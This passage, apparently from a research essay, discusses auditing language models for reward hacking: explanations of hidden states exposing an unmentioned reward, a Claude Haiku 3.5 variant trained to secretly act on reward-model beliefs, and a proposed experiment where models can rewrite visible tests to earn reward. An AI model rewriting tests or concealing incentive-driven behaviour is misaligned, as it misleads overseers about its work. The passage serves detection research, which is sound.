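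The explanations can also mention rewards when the model's answer does not. In one test, a system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the explanations described it. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations and made the corresponding change to the hidden state, the model gave odd numbers more often. This suggests the explanations captured something the model used. But the reward was in the prompt, so the test shows awareness of a current incentive rather than a history of reward hacking.

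A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to secretly act on the same 52 beliefs about reward models as the Llama model in the Diff Mining experiments. AI agents that had the explanations and could talk to the model were able to identify these beliefs as the underlying cause of its behavior without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

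The explanations often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. General themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several tokens. An auditor could use the explanations to form a hypothesis about reward hacking and then test it with a measured direction or an experiment on the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for some open models. For any other model, an auditor would need the weights and enough computing power to train two more models of similar size.

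### An experiment on extreme values

A short search of recent preprints found no study comparing massive activations, outlier dimensions or attention sinks in models that learned reward hacking and matched models that did not. Wu and Tang's coding environment would suit a first study. Researchers could train copies of one base model under three rewards, keeping the prompts, algorithm and number of steps the same.

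| Run | Can the model rewrite the visible tests? | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable reward | Yes | Passing the visible tests, even after a rewrite |
| Sound reward | Yes | Passing a locked copy of the original tests |
| Harmless habit | Yes | Passing the locked tests and adding a fixed comment to the code |

Unlike in Wu and Tang's control, the model in the sound run would still be able to rewrite the tests, so the only difference would be whether rewriting is rewarded. The harmless-habit run would show whether any newly rewarded behaviour changes the extremes. Each reward would need at least five random seeds. The researchers should also save the weights in a format more precise than bfloat16, which could hide small changes.

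All the models should then process the same texts, including web pages, coding prompts, and honest and hacked answers prepared in advance. If each model processed its own answers, differences in the code could look like effects of training. For each measure M, such as the peak activation, the sink ratio or the variance of an outlier dimension, the researchers would calculate

change = M in the trained model − M in the base model

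Comparing each run with the base model shows how much reinforcement learning changes M under any reward, and comparing the two rewards shows whether hacking has a further effect. With five seeds per reward, if the choice of reward had no effect, the changes in all five exploitable runs would be larger than in all five sound runs, or all smaller, in 2 of 252 cases, or about 0.8% of the time. With ten measures, the chance of at least one such result could be as high as 8%, so the researchers should choose the main measure in advance.

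Training on easier problems with the exploitable reward would produce more models that, like Phi, could hack but seldom did. If their extreme activations resembled those of the hacking models, the measure would be responding to something other than the learned behaviour. The researchers should also test any threshold on a different exploit, such as padding answers to raise a reward model's score, and compare its accuracy with that of the shortcut direction.

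The peak at the first token will probably change little or not at all, because massive activations largely persist through fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changes the weights so little. Changes at later tokens are more plausible, since those tokens' hidden states can depend on the problem and the code. A null result would be informative only if the peak varied little between seeds. If it varied by 0.1%, the experiment could rule out a 1% effect of hacking, but if it varied by 5%, the experiment could miss an effect of that size.
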